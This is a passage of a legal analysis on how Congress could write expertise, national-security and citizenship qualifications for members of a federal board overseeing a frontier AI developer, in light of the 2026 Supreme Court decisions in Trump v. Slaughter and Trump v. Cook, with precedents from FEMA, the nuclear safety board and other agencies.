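The testing clause has a weakness under the minimum-capacity test that it did not have under Taft's. Because it applies to only two of the board's seven seats, the President's lawyers could argue that testing experience cannot be a minimum requirement for membership. A drafter could answer this by giving those two seats duties that require the experience. For example, the statute could require one of the two members to review each safety evaluation and certify that it was sound before the board votes on a release.

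As a fallback, Congress could create a chief safety officer whom the board appoints and supervises, and put the strictest technical requirements on that job. Even Volokh should accept these requirements, because he makes an exception for inferior officers, and they would still apply if a court struck down the requirements for board members. However, the board could appoint this officer only if it counted as the head of a department, because the Appointments Clause limits who may appoint inferior officers.

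### What the Court decided in *Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has five members who serve seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party. Its statute gave FTC members the same for-cause protection that the Sanders bill would give its commissioners.

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He designated a new chair, and the old one resigned a few weeks later, which left two members from each party. In March he fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Trump had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. He told both commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse either of misconduct.

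Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In that case, the Supreme Court had upheld the same FTC provision after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner. This time, the Court paused the district court's order and took the case before the appeals court had ruled. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 against Slaughter.

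Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court reasons roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the President.
2. No President can carry out the laws alone, so officers must exercise some of this power on the President's behalf.
3. Voters hold the President responsible for what those officers do, so the President must be able to control them.
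4. A President cannot control officers whom the law forbids him to dismiss.

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, with "no part of the executive power" in it. Roberts replied that later decisions had abandoned this description. The Court overruled what was left of the case, except for the point that the rule need not cover a body that exercises no executive power.

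Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, relied heavily on historical practice. Congress had been creating commissions like the FTC since 1887, more than a dozen Presidents had accepted this, and dozens of agencies now had similar protection. Roberts rejected this "practice-makes-perfect theory of congressional power". He cited *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which struck down the legislative veto, a device that let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law. Congress had adopted nearly 300 such vetoes over 50 years, and the Court had said that their frequent use made it examine them more closely.

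Roberts's answer also weakens Brandeis's argument that long practice supports qualifications. A President's lawyers can now argue that the laws Brandeis cited in twenty-two footnotes show only how often Congress exceeded its power.

The earliest statutes offer stronger support. Roberts, like Taft, gave great weight to the First Congress's 1789 decision about removal, and the same Congress set qualifications for federal attorneys. No comparable statute from 1789 supported the FTC's removal protections. A lawyer defending an expertise requirement for an AI board should therefore start with the 1789 attorney statute and rely much less on the length of the later record.

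Even Sotomayor's answer to Roberts could be used against qualification requirements. She distinguished *Chadha* by arguing that the legislative veto violated the Constitution's explicit text, whereas the text does not mention the President's power to remove officers. But the text does expressly give the President the power to nominate them. A defender of qualifications would have to add that it does not specify who is eligible, so historical practice can still help fill that gap.

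### What the opinions say about qualifications and party balance

The Court did not rule on qualification or party-balance requirements in *Slaughter*, and nobody challenged the FTC's party cap. Roberts mentioned party balance only in a list of questions that *Humphrey's Executor* had left unclear, including whether it protected every commission with several members or only those "balanced along partisan lines". He also noted that in earlier cases the Court had struck out an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force, though the parties had not raised that issue here.

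Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote separately that he doubted the hoped-for neutral experts had ever run the agencies. William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner Roosevelt fired, was a former congressman who seems to have owed the job mainly to party loyalty and perhaps to connections with the lumber industry. The FTC statute capped party membership but did not require expertise, so Humphrey's appointment shows what can happen without such a requirement, not that Congress lacks the power to impose one.

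In her dissent, Sotomayor lists "bipartisan membership requirements" among the checks that Congress and past Presidents agreed on, and notes that agencies "sometimes" have "a background-expertise requirement". She treats both as ordinary features of a commission and never suggests that the majority's reasoning makes them invalid. But she worries that they may stop working. A President can get around a party rule "simply by firing all Commissioners of the opposite party", and her example is the FTC itself, which had only two members left, both Republicans. She adds that with enough firings, a President could reduce a commission to its chair.

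An expertise requirement has the same weakness, because it limits whom the President may appoint but does not protect appointees from removal. If two members of a seven-member AI board had testing experience and blocked a release that the President wanted, he could fire both that day. The other five could then approve the release unless the statute said otherwise.

### From removal to appointment

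An argument against qualifications based on *Slaughter* would start with the opinion's closing pages, where Roberts says that the President needs "officers he can trust" and that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". A statute that rules out the President's first choice for an AI board also interferes with his ability to work through people he trusts. The argument would conclude that if Congress may not make him keep a commissioner, it should not be able to make him choose appointees from backgrounds it has approved.

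The history Roberts cites gives this some support. In the 1789 debate, Madison described "appointing, overseeing, and controlling those who execute the laws" as executive by nature. Representative Fisher Ames said the President "must have a choice in selecting his assistants", and must be able to remove them when "the qualifications which induced their appointment cease to exist". Ames seems to have assumed that the President would be the judge of those qualifications.

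The Court's dislike of vague standards also helps the challenger. Slaughter's lawyers proposed that courts accept limits on removal whenever Congress acted reasonably. Roberts called this "neither limiting nor much of a principle", because it could put most of the government beyond the President's control. The challenger could object in a similar way to Taft's phrase "reasonable and relevant qualifications".

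There is also a practical argument for a stricter reading. *All the President's Men*, which appeared before *Slaughter*, says that firing officers does little for a President's agenda unless the President can also choose their replacements, and that the appointment power is at least as important as the removal power for controlling policy. On this view, it would be strange for the Court to protect the removal power completely while Congress remained free to restrict the appointment power.

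The other side can begin with *Myers*, in which Taft accepted qualifications while striking down a limit on removal. Roberts called *Myers* a "landmark" and built his opinion on it, and nothing in his opinion withdraws Taft's passage on qualifications. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because nobody had raised the question and the Court had no reason to discuss the passage.

The two powers also differ in the text of the Constitution. It does not mention a presidential power to remove officers, so the Court had to infer one, and it left no part of that power to Congress. The text does set out the appointment power and divides it between the President and Congress. As Sotomayor points out, the President nominates officers but can appoint them only with the Senate's consent, and only to offices "established by Law", which means by Congress. She used this to argue that the removal power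 need not be unlimited either. The majority rejected that argument but did not dispute her description of how appointments work.

Those words do not settle how far Congress may go. One could reply, as the restrictive scholars do, that the Constitution excluded any other checks by giving one to the Senate. Roberts's sentence about whom the President must work with lends this reply some support, because he begins it by saying that it is "up to the Senate" whether to confirm the people the President would prefer, and he mentions no role for the House.

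But that sentence also distinguishes people with whom the President "would prefer to work" from people with whom he "cannot work". He has no right to everyone he would prefer, because the Senate may refuse them, but Congress may not force on him someone with whom he cannot work. A requirement of five years' testing experience rules out some candidates he might have preferred, but it does not force anyone on him if hundreds of others qualify. Only one person could satisfy the continuity clause, however, so a President who distrusted that person would have to accept them or leave the seat empty. Read this way, *Slaughter* gives a new reason for the limit that Taft and Akerman had already set, that the President must have room to choose.

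At-will removal also weakens the case against qualification requirements. The main objection to forcing an officer on the President is that he would be responsible for someone he could not control. After *Slaughter*, he can dismiss a qualified member who ignores him and nominate another. The requirement still limits his choice of replacement, but he keeps control of the board.

The arguments against extending *Slaughter* to a broad expertise requirement seem stronger than the arguments for doing so. A narrow requirement is harder to defend than it was before June 2026, because a court that wanted to strike it down could now quote a recent majority opinion as well as Akerman's advice. The three dissenters would probably uphold a modest requirement, so its defenders would need two votes from the six justices in the majority. None of the six has said in these opinions how they would vote. Extending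 *Slaughter* to qualifications would also threaten party caps, which exclude people for their affiliation regardless of their skills.

### Whether running a laboratory is executive power

All of this assumes that members of an AI board exercise executive power. If they did not, the rule in *Slaughter* would not apply to them, and the argument for extending it to appointments would lose its premise.

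Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power in Part III-B of his opinion, which every justice in the majority except Clarence Thomas joined. He observed that some bodies Congress has created have no governmental power of any kind. He cited the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists, all chartered by Congress, and suggested that they do not exercise the President's authority. He also left open whether the President must control functions "traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch".

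Managing a laboratory seems at first closer to running Georgetown University than to running the FTC. Roberts identified three executive powers at the FTC: making rules that bind the public, investigating companies and deciding cases against them, and suing in court on behalf of the United States. A board exercises none of these powers when it approves a training budget, hires a chief scientist or chooses a release date. Roberts also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", but a board running a laboratory mostly gives orders to its own employees.

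The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, shows how an exception might work. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No President had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111-year history. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that she could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because the President had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional.

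Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose all the directors of the first bank and 20 of the 25 directors of the second. Congress arranged this to prevent politicians from manipulating the currency. The Federal Reserve is much more powerful than either bank, but Roberts thought it was enough that the Fed follows the same principle, that monetary policy "should not be subject to political interference".

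Thomas's dissent could help defenders of an AI board. He argued that the early banks do not support the Federal Reserve's independence because they had no executive power. He quoted Alexander Hamilton, who had defended the first bank by arguing that its powers would "only concern the disposition of its own property". Defenders could say much the same of a board that only decides what to do with the developer's own computers and models.

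The comparison has serious problems, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the case as the only exception to *Slaughter* so far, and suggests that courts may look for founding-era models when asked for another. No AI developer existed then, and the nearest thing in these opinions to an early public enterprise that made a product is the Mint, which made coins. Its oversight board consisted mostly of Cabinet secretaries, whom the President could fire at any time.

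The early banks were also independent because they had private shareholders. The President appointed and could remove five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and shareholders elected the other 20. An AI board appointed entirely by the President would resemble the five more than the 20. Congress could copy the bank more closely by letting private shareholders elect most of a developer's directors, but then the federal appointees would no longer run the company.

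The board's duties are an even bigger obstacle. Congress would create the board because it thought a frontier developer too dangerous or important to leave in private hands, and it would probably tell the board what to protect. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that interpreting a law to carry out Congress's instructions is "the very essence" of executing it. A board that applies a statutory safety standard before each release does this, even if the standard binds only one company. Deciding which military agencies or foreign governments may use a model would be even harder to describe as private business.

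Adding other duties would weaken the argument further. In a footnote to *Cook*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that it was not approving new regulatory powers for the Federal Reserve that had little to do with monetary policy. If an AI board also licensed the developer's competitors, it would exercise power over private parties much as the FTC does. A drafter who hopes to use the exception should give licensing to another agency.

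Even then, it would be hard to find five votes for a second exception that had no eighteenth-century bank as a precedent. The majority in *Cook* had only five votes, even though the government had accepted that the Federal Reserve's protection was valid. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between *Cook* and *Slaughter*.

If the argument did succeed, it could affect qualifications as well as removal. People who exercise no significant authority under federal law are not officers of the United States, so the Appointments Clause would not protect the President's choice of them, and Congress could set whatever qualifications it liked. The Office of Legal Counsel would resist this because it thinks the clause covers government corporations. A drafter should therefore assume that the members of an AI board are officers who exercise executive power and that the President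 can fire them at will, and each qualification should be defensible under those assumptions.

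## Writing a technical or safety expertise requirement

Congress can require expertise on a board in three ways. An open standard describes the person in words that call for judgment, such as "respected expert". A countable threshold sets a requirement that can be checked against a résumé, usually a number of years of experience. A whole-board mix requires a range of backgrounds across the membership without setting requirements for most individual seats. The choice affects how easily a President can satisfy the clause with a weak candidate and how well the clause would survive a challenge.

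### Three existing clauses

| Office | Wording | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FEMA Administrator | "a demonstrated ability in and knowledge of emergency management and homeland security" | Open |
| FEMA Administrator | "not less than 5 years of executive leadership and management experience", public or private | Countable |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, all five members | "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", with competence relevant to the board's oversight work | Open |
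| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) board, all nine members | "management expertise" relative to a large company, nonprofit, government or academic organization | Open |
| TVA board as a whole | At least seven members who live in the area it serves | Countable, whole-board |

The nuclear safety board has the most demanding of these clauses, because a nominee must be "respected" as well as knowledgeable. Congress created the board in 1988 to advise the Energy Secretary on safety at defense nuclear sites. Nobody certifies who is respected, so a determined President could stretch the word. But the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the National Academy of Sciences to keep a list of qualified people "to assist the President", a requirement Congress added in 2019. The President does not have to choose from the list, so it avoids the main objection to the Sanders bill's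 lists. Senators can still ask why a nominee is not on it.

The board's conflict-of-interest rule is also worth copying. Members may not work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with them. The rule applies only while members serve, so a contractor's engineer can qualify by resigning and cutting financial ties. The Sanders bill's two-year bar would exclude an engineer who had just left an AI company in the same way.

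However, strict wording cannot make a President fill the seats. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DNFSB Board* page lists two members and three vacancies, which leaves the board one member short of its quorum. The statute gives the President 180 days after a term expires to either nominate someone or explain the delay to a Senate committee. Vacancies would do more harm on an AI board, which would have to make decisions for a company every week.

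The TVA is closer in structure to an AI board because it is a government corporation that runs a large technical business. Yet Congress left most of the technical knowledge to its management. None of the directors has to know anything about electricity, but under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, they must hire a chief executive with senior management experience and give "particular consideration" to candidates with expertise in the electric industry.

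The directors' requirement is easy to meet on paper. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that criticizes recent choices for the TVA board, profiles an insurance agent who had sat on a local electric board and a former chief executive of a cancer center. Running a cancer center is management experience, but it doesn't prepare anyone to judge a reactor or a power grid. A similar clause might be enough for an AI board that only set budgets and hired executives, but it would be a poor choice for one that decided whether a model was safe to release.

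Requirements for the mix of members across a whole board can be much vaguer than the TVA's residency rule. In the late 1970s, a Senate committee proposed that every regulatory commission have members with "various talents, backgrounds, occupations, and experience", according to the Congressional Research Service. Almost any group of people would meet this requirement. A requirement has more effect when it reserves a specific number of seats, but a President can still delay complying. If two of seven members must be safety experts, the President can fill the first five seats with people who aren't safety experts without breaking the rule.

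Congress often does not require commissioners to have any expertise. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, names seven commissions with no expertise requirement in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter*. One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the law requires more expertise of people who advise on nuclear safety than of some who regulate it. Kelliher says Presidents usually chose well-qualified commissioners anyway, but he expects loyalty to count for more now that Presidents can fire commissioners at will. That strengthens the case for putting a requirement in the statute, though Kelliher also expects *Slaughter* to encourage challenges to such requirements.

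### How the FEMA requirement has worked

FEMA offers the fullest record of an expertise requirement in use. After Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, the Senate committee that criticized FEMA's leader recommended that future leaders have "significant experience in crisis management", as well as substantial management experience. In October 2006, Congress enacted a weaker requirement of five years of executive experience in any field and only "ability" and "knowledge" in emergency management. Read literally, the clause allows an Administrator who has never held a job in emergency management.

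This wording seems to exclude few of the people best qualified to run FEMA, though President George W. Bush complained that the law excluded many of them. Few of the best-qualified people would lack knowledge of emergency management, and the five-year threshold might exclude a brilliant junior official but few other strong candidates. The Congressional Research Service notes that Bush did not make clear whether or how the requirement conflicted with the Appointments Clause.

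He could have made a better argument based on the Administrator's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Administrator is the President's principal adviser on emergency management and may be brought into the Cabinet by the President during a disaster. The Office of Legal Counsel had argued in 1996 that Congress has less freedom to set qualifications for officers who work that closely with the President.

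Three members of Congress urged Bush to "reconsider" and to join them in calling for "the highest professional qualifications" at FEMA. The disagreement made little practical difference for the next eighteen years. Five people served as permanent Administrator under four Presidents in that time, and all had years or decades of experience in emergency management, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Senate Confirms Unqualified Cameron Hamilton to Lead FEMA*. The Union is an advocacy group that opposed Hamilton, the sixth permanent Administrator.

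In January 2025 Cameron Hamilton, a former Navy SEAL and Republican congressional candidate, became FEMA's acting head. He had no experience in emergency management, according to *How a fired FEMA leader got a second chance from Trump* (Frank, 2026). The administration had put him in charge of FEMA's disaster recovery division, a job that does not need Senate confirmation. Whoever holds that job runs the agency when it has no permanent head or deputy. The 2006 clause limits who may be "appointed" Administrator, so an acting head can arguably do the work without meeting the requirement.

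Hamilton led FEMA for 15 weeks. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem fired him in May 2025, the day after he told Congress that the country needed the agency. FEMA had four temporary leaders in all, according to The Yeshiva World's *Fired FEMA Chief Returns as Trump's Nominee to Lead Embattled Agency*. The Union of Concerned Scientists called three acting heads, including Hamilton, unqualified in its May 2026 statement, *Cameron Hamilton*. The last acting head, Bob Fenton, was a longtime senior FEMA official.

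Relying on acting heads has a drawback even when they know the work. Craig Fugate, who led FEMA under President Obama, said an acting head is "not in a position to bring new programs online" (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*).

In May 2026 President Trump nominated Hamilton as permanent Administrator, which made the legal requirement impossible to ignore. Critics said that he did not meet it. The Department of Homeland Security replied that he "meets all statutory requirements". The wording gives both sides something to work with:

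- **Five years of executive leadership.** Hamilton's time as acting head and about eight months as a vice president of a technology company, a job described in E&E News' *Six things to know about Trump's FEMA nominee*, add up to roughly one year. The rest would have to come from earlier in his career. The clause does not define "executive", so people can disagree about whether leading a small team counts.
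- **Ability and knowledge.** Hamilton had never led an emergency management agency before joining FEMA, a gap that PBS's *Trump nominates Cameron Hamilton to lead FEMA* expected senators to raise. But his supporters could argue that he had demonstrated his ability during those 15 weeks. MaryAnn Tierney, a former senior FEMA official, praised working with him, though she said he knew that his technical knowledge "was not deep".

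If service as an acting head counts, a President can place someone in the job temporarily and then cite that service as the qualification.

Hamilton also had support from people who knew the field, including Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who once ran Florida's emergency agency. Hamilton may turn out to be a good Administrator, but the Senate probably did not look closely at whether he met the requirement. He was one of ten nominees at his hearing, and Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that this made proper screening harder. John Fetterman was the only Democrat on the committee to support him (Frank, 2026, *FEMA nominee wins committee approval over Democratic opposition*). On August 7 the full Senate confirmed him together with 73 other nominees, largely along party lines. A vote on 74 people at once gives little reason to trust the Senate's scrutiny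 as much as *All the President's Men* does.

A more specific threshold might not have prevented the dispute. The head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement must have five years of professional experience in law enforcement and five in management. When Bush nominated Julie Myers to the post in June 2005, some senators thought her experience fell short, and the full Senate did not vote. Bush then appointed her while the Senate was in recess, and she had served for nearly two years when the Senate confirmed her in December 2007. Senators disagreed about her experience even though the requirement gave a clear number, so a drafter who uses a number should also define the work that counts toward it.

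### How the types of wording fare in court

These types of requirement do not all have the same status under the readings of the Constitution. The table assumes that the AI board's members are principal officers and that many people can meet the requirement.

| Wording | Taft and Akerman | Office of Legal Counsel, July 1996 | Minimum-capacity test | Volokh and the 1989 memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
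| "Demonstrated ability and knowledge" | Valid | Probably valid | Probably valid | Invalid |
| "Respected experts" | Valid | Probably valid | Probably invalid | Invalid |
| Five years in the field | Valid | Probably valid | Doubtful | Invalid |
| Two seats for experts | Valid | Probably valid | Doubtful unless those seats have special duties | Invalid |
| President must "consider" or "seek" experts | Valid | Valid | Probably valid | Uncertain |

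West would accept all five. The minimum-capacity test separates them most clearly. Ability and knowledge are close to what the test allows Congress to demand, but a capable person might have no reputation in the field or only four years' experience.

A duty to consider expertise is the easiest requirement to defend because it excludes nobody. Congress imposed one for a deputy director in the White House drug policy office, for whom the President "shall take into consideration" scientific, educational or professional background. But a President can consider a nominee's lack of experience and nominate the person anyway.

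Open standards, like the one for the national archivist, involve the same trade-off. The best compromise is probably a modest, countable threshold that people can meet in many different jobs, because senators can check it and many candidates remain eligible.

### Defining expertise in AI safety

When the First Congress required attorneys to be learned in the law, it could rely on an established profession. AI safety has no license or standard examination, and people use the term for different kinds of work. One person tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, another trains models to behave as intended, and a third looks for discrimination in hiring software. All three might reasonably call themselves AI safety experts, but they would not be equally useful on a board that approves the release of frontier models.

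Naming tasks is therefore better than using the label alone. For this board, the tasks would include testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or failures, designing safeguards, and investigating accidents. A drafter might also accept safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power. They know how complex systems fail and how organizations ignore warnings, though they would need help judging the evidence about a particular model. Accepting them widens the field of candidates, so it makes sense to let them fill some, but not all, of the expert seats.

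Congress then has to decide what evidence of expertise to require:

- **Degrees** are easy to check. The Congressional Research Service points out that a specific credential is easier to verify than a "related educational background". But a computer science degree does not show that its holder has ever studied safety.
- **Publications** let outsiders judge the quality of someone's research. However, a requirement to publish favors academics over people whose employers keep their work confidential, and a minimum number of papers rewards quantity.
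- **Years of work** are familiar from other statutes and open to people from many backgrounds. They measure time rather than skill, and in a young field a high number can exclude nearly everyone. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in 2017. Nobody in 2026 could have ten years' experience with it.

Three to five years of relevant work is probably the best basis for an expertise requirement. Degrees and publications can help show what a nominee did in those years, but they need not be mandatory.

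The wording also has to last as technology changes. In 1871 Congress could ask steamboat inspectors for practical experience with steam navigation, but the same words would be of little use once ships ran on diesel. The term "large language models" could also become outdated, and so could a definition based on the computing power used to train a model. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration needs "experience in a field directly related to aviation", which covers both propeller planes and drones. "AI systems" is similarly broad, but the listed tasks would exclude people whose only experience is installing a chatbot.

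Another way to keep the requirement current is to let an agency define the expertise and update the definition by regulation, but choosing the agency is difficult. An agency the President controls could weaken the definition just before a nomination, and if the AI board writes it, members could shape the rules for their own successors. It would be safer to keep the basic requirement in the statute and have the National Academy of Sciences maintain a nonbinding list of qualified people, as it does for nuclear safety. Congress could also set a date to review the clause, in case it has come to exclude people whose skills did not exist when Congress wrote it.

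It is harder to avoid favoring the few companies that build frontier models. A clause that requires experience "at a frontier AI developer" would limit the expert seats to those companies' current and former employees, so the companies' hiring decisions would help determine who could serve. Counting equivalent work elsewhere avoids this, but it would make some people eligible who have never worked with an unreleased model.

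The developer's former staff would know its systems best, but they might be reluctant to find fault with decisions that they or their friends had made. Congress could allow only one board member who had worked for the developer in the past five years, and require every member to give up any financial interest in it or its competitors. This would exclude fewer people than a ban on all recent employees. Each restriction still shrinks the field, so a drafter should count the people who meet all of them.

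### Sample wordings

The first sample adapts the nuclear safety board's clause:

> Members shall be respected experts in AI safety, with demonstrated competence relevant to the functions of the Board.

This clause would suit an advisory board, but a board that runs a company also needs people who understand finance, security and large organizations, and the clause would exclude most of them. It also doesn't define "AI safety", so a President could nominate a friendly investor who had given a few speeches on the subject and challenge senators to prove that the investor was not respected. The clause would probably satisfy Taft, but it is the weakest of the three samples under the minimum-capacity test.

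The second sample uses a countable threshold for two seats:

> At least two members shall each have five years' full-time experience, within the ten years before nomination, in testing AI systems for dangerous behavior or in designing safeguards against it. Work for a company, university, government or nonprofit counts equally.

This clause describes the work more precisely than the testing clause considered earlier, and its ten-year limit excludes people who left the field long ago. But it would admit a junior tester with five uneventful years and reject a researcher who made important discoveries in three. "Full-time" would also cause disputes over professors who teach and managers who supervise tests without running them. Congress could reduce these disputes by counting supervision and dropping "full-time", though that would make the threshold easier to meet on paper.

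The third sample combines an open standard with a lower threshold and applies both to temporary members:

> At least two members shall have demonstrated ability in assessing or reducing serious risks from AI systems, including at least three years of such work in any sector. Before a hearing, each nominee to these seats shall give the Senate a public account of that work. No one may fill one of these seats, even temporarily, without meeting this requirement.

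This is probably the best of the three. The ability standard gives senators a reason to examine the quality of the nominee's work, and the three-year minimum stops a President from relying on a few weeks in an acting job. The public account excludes nobody and places the duty on the nominee rather than on the President. The TVA's statute similarly requires directors to disclose their energy investments to Congress.

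It still has weaknesses. "Serious risks" is open to interpretation, and a President could claim that work on minor software faults qualifies. The two seats would also need special duties to be safer under the minimum-capacity test. The ban on unqualified temporary members could leave both seats empty for months, and if the statute required an expert's certification before each release, the board could not approve any models during that time.

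## Writing a national-security credential requirement

An AI board would also need members who can judge threats from foreign governments, and a drafter may try to get them by requiring "national-security credentials". The phrase can mean four different things:

- past work in national security
- a current security clearance
- citizenship, or freedom from foreign ties
- civilian or military status

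A retired general might have decades of experience, no current clearance and a consulting contract with a foreign government. A drafter should therefore decide which of the four the board needs and write a separate clause for each. Existing statutes offer these models:

| Office | What the statute demands | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | "extensive background in national security, organizational management, and appropriate technical fields" | Experience |
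| Director of National Intelligence | "extensive national security expertise" | Experience |
| US Trade Representative | Must never have "directly represented, aided, or advised a foreign entity" in trade talks or disputes with the US government | Foreign ties |
| Secretary of Defense | Appointment "from civilian life", seven or ten years after active duty as a regular officer | Civilian status |

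None of the four statutes requires a security clearance, and there are good reasons not to require one. The Congressional Research Service lists thirteen kinds of qualification that Congress has used for executive posts, and clearances are not among them.

### Experience in national security

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, resembles an AI board with security duties because it too oversees large laboratories doing dangerous and secret work. The statutory text published by the Department of Energy (2024) requires its head to have a background in all three of national security, management and relevant technical fields, so a general without technical training or a physicist without management experience would not qualify. That requirement makes sense for one person running an agency, but on a board Congress can divide the three backgrounds among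 several seats, which gives the President far more candidates for each.

The statute also requires the head to be "well qualified" to manage the weapons programs in a way that protects national security. This requirement adds little, since a President will always say that about a nominee.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the intelligence statute requires the Director to have national security "expertise", but requires the Principal Deputy Director to have national security "experience" and management expertise. A professor who has studied nuclear strategy for thirty years has expertise but may have no experience. Neither word is precise. In February 2025 the Senate confirmed Tulsi Gabbard as Director, 52 to 48, although she had never worked for an intelligence agency. Her supporters could point to her military service and her work on House committees that dealt with defense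 and foreign affairs.

As with AI safety, it is better to name the qualifying tasks. For an AI board, these might include protecting sensitive technology from foreign spies, assessing other countries' technical programs, and overseeing the military use of new technology. Thousands of people have spent five years on such work in government, the armed forces, companies or research institutes, so the requirement should leave the "ample room for choice" that Akerman wanted.

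A seat for a "former senior national-security official" is riskier. Only people promoted by earlier administrations could fill it, and a new President may distrust most of them. After *Slaughter*, the President's lawyers would probably argue that Congress was forcing him to work with his predecessors' appointees.

### Citizenship and foreign ties

Citizenship is the easiest security requirement to defend. It excludes very few of the people a President is likely to nominate. Akerman accepted it in 1871, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration must be a citizen.

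If Congress wants only citizens on the board, it has to say so in the board's own statute. Federal spending laws regularly bar the use of appropriated money to pay noncitizens in most federal jobs in the continental United States, but the Congressional Research Service points out that this rule has many exceptions, including one for permanent residents seeking citizenship.

The spending rule also covers agencies in which the government owns most of the stock. If the developer became such an agency and Congress paid its salaries, the rule could apply to its researchers, some of whom may be in the country on temporary visas. A drafter who wants to keep those researchers should write an exception.

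Foreign ties are harder to define. The strictest rule of this kind is in the Trade Representative's statute, where Congress added it through the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. It covers work for foreign governments and political parties, has no time limit, and treats an hour's advice the same as ten years of lobbying. The Justice Department warned Congress in November 1995 that the rule "would raise serious constitutional concerns", and the Office of Legal Counsel declared it void in a July 1996 opinion.

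The office's main objection was that the rule excluded many of the people best qualified for the post, but its three-page opinion did not estimate how many experts the rule excluded or left eligible. Lawyers who had represented only American companies could still serve, as could trade officials who had never worked for another government. The opinion also did not consider whether a narrower rule, such as a five-year limit, would have been valid.

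Congress never accepted the Justice Department's opinion that the law had no legal effect. After the department issued that opinion, Congress waived the rule for two Presidents' nominees, Charlene Barshefsky in 1997 and Robert Lighthizer in 2017. Lighthizer had worked for Brazil in a trade dispute in the 1980s.

Copying the trade rule loosely would do more damage on an AI board. If Congress barred anyone who had "aided or advised a foreign government" on AI, it would exclude researchers who had helped the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Those researchers are some of the people best prepared to oversee a developer. The trade rule applied only to work on negotiations or disputes with the United States. An AI clause could cover only work done in the past five years for governments that Congress has named as adversaries. Congress could also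 forbid members to take money or instructions from any foreign government while they serve, which would protect their loyalty without excluding anyone for past work.

### Civilian and military status

Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to come "from civilian life". A former regular officer must also have been off active duty for seven years, or ten if the officer was a general or admiral. This waiting period does not apply to former enlisted personnel or to officers who served only in the reserves or National Guard.

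Congress created the office in 1947 with a ten-year wait for all regular officers, and later cut it to seven. As the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Restrictions Relating to Prior Military Service of the Secretary of Defense* explains, Congress can change such a rule or suspend it for one person. It has suspended this one three times:

| Nominee | President | Waiver | Votes for and against |
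| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| George Marshall | Harry Truman | September 1950 | |
| James Mattis | Donald Trump | January 2017 | House 268–151, Senate 81–17 |
| Lloyd Austin | Joe Biden | January 2021 | House 326–78, Senate 69–27 |

In Marshall's waiver, Congress said that it did not mean to approve of more military men as Secretary of Defense. No President asked for another waiver for 66 years, but then two asked within about four years, and Congress granted both. Late in 2021 Congress restored the ten-year wait for generals and admirals, which suggests that it still wanted the rule.

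The rule is meant to keep the armed forces under civilian control. A drafter might similarly worry that recently retired officers on an AI board could favor military customers over others. But these officers may also know the most about how the armed forces use AI, and a long waiting period would exclude them from a seat reserved for people with security experience.

The intelligence statute offers a better model for a board. According to the Congressional Research Service, no more than one of the Director and the Principal Deputy may be an officer in active status. Under the statute, it is also normally "desirable" for one of them to be such an officer or to understand military intelligence, but this does not bind the President. An AI statute could likewise limit recent officers to one or two of the seven seats, which would keep them from dominating the board while leaving each of them eligible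 to serve.

### What a waiver does to the President's choice

A waiver is an ordinary law, so both houses must pass it, and the President must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. The House therefore gets a vote on a named nominee, which the Appointments Clause does not give it. A waiver can also give a minority of senators more power, because Senate rules have generally required 60 votes to end debate on a bill but, since 2013, only a majority to end debate on a nomination to an executive office.

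A credential requirement that only Congress can waive can give the House a say over a nominee who doesn't meet it, when otherwise only the Senate would vote. On September 8, 2026, President Trump announced that he was nominating Hung Cao as Secretary of the Navy, a post with its own seven-year wait for former officers. Barrett's *Cao needs special waiver from Congress to become Navy secretary* (2026) reported that Elaine Luria, a Navy veteran running for Congress, had pointed out the rule on social media the weekend before. Cao still needed a waiver when senators questioned him on November 17, as AP's *Trump’s pick for Navy secretary acknowledges the Iran war is straining military* (2026) reported. By then Republicans had lost the midterm elections, so if the outgoing Congress does not pass the waiver, Cao will need the agreement of a Democratic House.

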